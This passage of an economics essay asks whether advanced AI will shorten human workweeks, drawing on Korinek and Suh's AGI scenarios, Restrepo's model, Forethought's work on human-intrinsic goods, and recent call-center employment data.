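Altman's reasons are about what people want, but people can only work for pay if someone will pay them. A translator may want to earn more money, outdo her neighbors and be useful. She will have a full week of paid work only if customers will buy 40 hours of her translation at a wage she can accept. If software does the job for a few cents, she may still keep busy for the same reasons, but not necessarily in paid work.

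### Helper or replacement

Suppose an architect spends half her time drawing and half talking with clients. If AI takes over only the drawing, she can serve twice as many clients, and her hourly pay can rise because they still need her. The earlier reasoning about hours still applies in that case, so higher pay shortens her week slowly, if at all. If AI can also talk with the clients, they no longer need her and won't pay her more than the AI would cost.

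*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how a whole economy could pass from the first case to the second. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can. The paper divides all work into small tasks, some of which take much more computing than others. In the model, machines can do every task up to a certain difficulty, and that limit rises over time. The tasks depend on each other, so doing more of one is worth little without more of the rest, just as extra engines are worth little to a carmaker without extra wheels.

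Automation raises wages at first, because people can concentrate on the tasks machines can't do while machines produce more of everything else. But as those tasks become fewer, people crowd into them until there are more people than the tasks require, and some have to do work that machines can also do. From then on, people earn only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

This happens when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K+L), where K is how much work machines can supply and L is how much people can supply. If machines can supply ten times as much as people, that share is ten-elevenths, or 91%. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with that ratio, wages rise to nearly seven times their level without automation. They then fall by about 85%, almost back to where they started, as the automated share rises from about 83% to 91%. Rising wages would therefore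 be poor evidence that people were safe from replacement.

New machines can also make human work scarce again, as long as there are still tasks that only people can do. Korinek and Suh simulate four possibilities.

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
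| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some hard ones remain | Collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year |

Altman's post-superintelligence world resembles the AGI scenarios if robots can also do physical work. If they can't yet, it may be closer to the last row.

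Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI will be able to do any job, given enough computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality and crafts, which need not. AI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work, though people may still work alongside it. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people, because the computing power is more valuable elsewhere.

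In Restrepo's model, a worker can't earn more than the value of the computing it would take to replace them. That value stays above zero because a computer doing a waiter's job can't design a power plant at the same time. But it stops rising while the economy keeps growing, so workers' share of income shrinks toward zero.

Restrepo nevertheless concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because people could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In *Discussion*, a reply to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers much less certain. They point out that he compares full automation with none, while today's workers already have partial automation. This matters because, in Korinek and Suh's example, wages end up about where they were before any automation but far below their peak. Restrepo also accepts that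 his argument fails if people in the AI-free zone would have to compete with AI companies for scarce resources.

### What lower wages would do to hours

Both models take the amount of work people offer as given, so they don't predict the length of the workweek. The earlier model of how people choose their hours can give a rough estimate of it. The table uses the values that match the past decline in hours (σ at 1.75 and φ at 0.5) and starts from a 40-hour week. The payments could come from the government or from shares in AI companies.

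| Hourly wage | Weekly payment, whether or not the person works | Hours worked per week |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | None | 35 |
| Halves | None | 46 |
| Halves | Same as old weekly pay | 23 |
| Halves | Three times old weekly pay | 10 |
| Halves | Nine times old weekly pay | 4 |

When their wages halve, people with no other income work longer to make up part of the loss, as long as someone will hire them. If a few investors own the machines and keep all the gains, Altman could be right that people will be busy, but those workers would have little reason to be secretly happy about it.

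Large payments have the opposite effect and make even the four-hour workweek possible because, unlike a raise, they don't increase the pay people lose by taking an hour off. American lottery winners cut their earnings by roughly as much per dollar won as these values imply, though Swedish winners cut theirs by much less.

Payments on this scale are conceivable if AI makes the economy grow fast enough. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18% a year, enough to multiply it by nine in just over 13 years. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Whether Altman's forecast holds could therefore depend more on who receives the income from AI than on how much people want.

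Competition might still keep some people at work. If everyone receives nine times their old pay whether or not they work, a 40-hour week at half the old wage would add less than 6% to a person's income. That small gain could still be enough to outbid a neighbor for the last house in the best school district.

### Work that people want from people

A machine's cost limits a person's wage only if customers don't care whether a person or a machine does the work. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) calls goods "human-intrinsic" when a person's involvement is part of what the customer is buying, as at a concert with human performers. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, the economist Alex Imas called the market for such goods the "relational sector" and suggested that they would stay scarce because the number of people is limited.

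Restrepo suspects that AI could provide the human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best human ones, knows its patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks who would still insist on seeing a person. Thompson and colleagues reply with the example of sport, where human struggle is part of what spectators value. Both could be right, since patients go to therapy to get better, while football fans want to watch people play.

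Forethought's essay shows how a mild preference for human services could keep people in demand. It measures a person's satisfaction as

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is now the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten points of satisfaction and human services only one. But if L stays at 1 while K grows from 1 to 5 to 10, the share of spending that goes to human services rises from 9% to 52% to 99%. People already have nearly all the satisfaction they can get from machine-made goods, so they spend their money on the one thing that is still scarce. This is better support for Altman than his remark that people always want more, because it explains why they would want more from each other.

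The essay nevertheless concludes that human services probably won't keep labor's share of income high. Other things will be scarce too, such as natural beaches, and people may never tire of some things machines could provide, such as extra years of life. Human services also take up the customer's time. Altman expects people to keep valuing meals they cook for each other, but a person can eat only so many meals, and each home-cooked one would replace a tastier, healthier meal that a robot could make.

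Customers' time also limits how much work these services could provide. An hour of a therapist's work takes an hour of the client's time. If all paid work were like that and everyone worked 40 hours a week, everyone would also have to spend 40 hours a week as a client. Concerts create even less work for each hour customers spend, because a few musicians can play for thousands of people. But a handmade chair might take a carpenter a week to make and take none of the buyer's time. Filling everyone's workweek with work done by people would therefore require a lot of demand for things like handmade chairs.

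Society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Enough of them could keep wages rising even after machines could do everything, but the economy would lose more and more potential output. In their simulation of a government that slows automation to raise wages as fast as possible, the economy eventually loses almost all of its potential output.

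Competition for rank may create less human work than Altman's argument suggests. Forethought uses the term "contest goods" for positional goods such as legal services, marketing and military equipment. If two companies suing each other both use AI lawyers, each has a reason to buy more legal work when the other does, but AI does the extra work. Competition could therefore continue forever without keeping many people busy. It would require human work mainly in contests like sport, or where people compete for status by hiring other people.

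### Does an unpaid project count as work?

Even if nobody would pay for their work, people could fill their days with their own projects. Thompson and colleagues note that Restrepo's model may leave out the fulfillment people get from work. Once people have met their basic needs, they may care more about creating and learning, and full automation could hinder both.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of which tasks people want AI to do for them, found some sign of this. People who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted somewhat less of it. Those who had already used AI for a task were more eager to automate it. This may mean that reluctance fades with experience, but people who dislike automation may also be less likely to try it.

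A woman who lives on payments from an AI fund might teach piano for four hours a week and spend another 36 building a boat. She would be as busy as Altman predicts, but standard figures for working hours would include only the piano lessons.

Her workweek is best counted as four hours. Technology was supposed to free people from having to work so much for a living, and it has done that for her. She can leave the boat in the shed for a month without losing income or asking a boss. If the boat counted as work, Altman's forecast could hardly fail, because very few people would spend all their free time doing nothing.

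Unpaid care could keep people busy even if AI did most jobs. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that economists should distinguish the loss of paid tasks from the loss of roles that people value. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but that after AGI "we would not be missed". An elderly mother would still miss the son who looks after her for no pay, even if the economy might not. If people want to be useful, as Altman believes, many may find caring for someone more satisfying than a job a machine could do. They would be busy, but with fewer hours of paid work.

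### Fewer hours or fewer workers

Demand for human work could fall long before AI can do most jobs, without shortening the workweek. Suppose an insurer employs 100 clerks for 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in total, and AI reduces the work needed from them by a fifth, to 3,200 hours. The insurer could keep all 100 clerks and move them to 32 hours, or keep 80 of them at 40 hours and dismiss 20. Average hours across the original 100 people fall by the same amount either way, but average hours among those still employed fall only if the insurer keeps everyone.

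Unlike shorter hours, dismissals reduce the costs that come with each employee, such as health insurance, and let the insurer keep its most productive clerks. Most of the staff may also prefer dismissals if they expect to be among the 80 who keep their full pay. Shorter hours make more sense if dismissals are expensive, or if the insurer expects to need the clerks again and doesn't want to train new ones. Everyone can go home earlier if AI takes over a fifth of each clerk's tasks, but not if it replaces one whole department, because the people in that department then have nothing left to do.

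Governments can encourage shorter hours through short-time work schemes, which replace part of the pay that workers lose when their employer cuts hours instead of jobs. German employers used one widely during the 2009 recession and the 2020 pandemic. If a clerk earning $1,600 a week goes from 40 hours to 32, she loses $320. A scheme that replaces 60% of the loss pays her $192, so her income falls by 8% instead of 20%. Her employer keeps its trained staff and pays only for the hours they work.

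These schemes suit a temporary slump. If AI took over the work permanently, the government would have to keep paying indefinitely, and clerks might stay with an insurer that no longer needed them instead of moving to employers that did.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models a future in which automation mainly reduces the number of jobs. A job still needs a person as long as it has at least one core task that AI can't do. As the economy approaches full automation, fewer of these jobs remain, but the average income per job need not fall. A small group could therefore keep working full weeks for good pay while everyone else had no job. Altman's forecast would then hold only for that group.

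### Call centers

Call centers may be an early example of employers cutting jobs. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that call centers worldwide employ 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Employment has been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without such a drop. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

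If call centers had kept everyone and cut hours by the same proportion, a 40-hour week would have shrunk by about two hours. Revelio Labs counted workers but not their hours, so those who remain may also be working less. But call centers tend to have high turnover, so they can easily cut jobs by not replacing people who leave.

Restrepo includes customer support among his examples of supplementary work, some of which AI might leave to people. But Altman once said customer support would be "totally gone", according to *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026). A 5.3% decline is far smaller than that, and some countries are still hiring. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That figure includes information technology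 and other office services as well as call centers, so the industry could grow even if its call centers did not.

AI may also be helping to move some of this work between countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labor across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. That could raise employment in the Philippines while reducing it in richer countries. But the global total has fallen, so moving jobs can't explain all of the losses.

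Some job losses have causes other than AI. Employment in Jamaica's outsourcing sector fell by a third in two years, to about 40,000, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). The head of the industry's association blamed low productivity, a shortage of suitable workers and Hurricane Melissa.

Many former call center workers soon find other work. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of those who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into better-paid fields such as technical support or software. This fits Altman's forecast that people will stay busy, but most who took lower-paid jobs probably did so for reasons other than wanting more.
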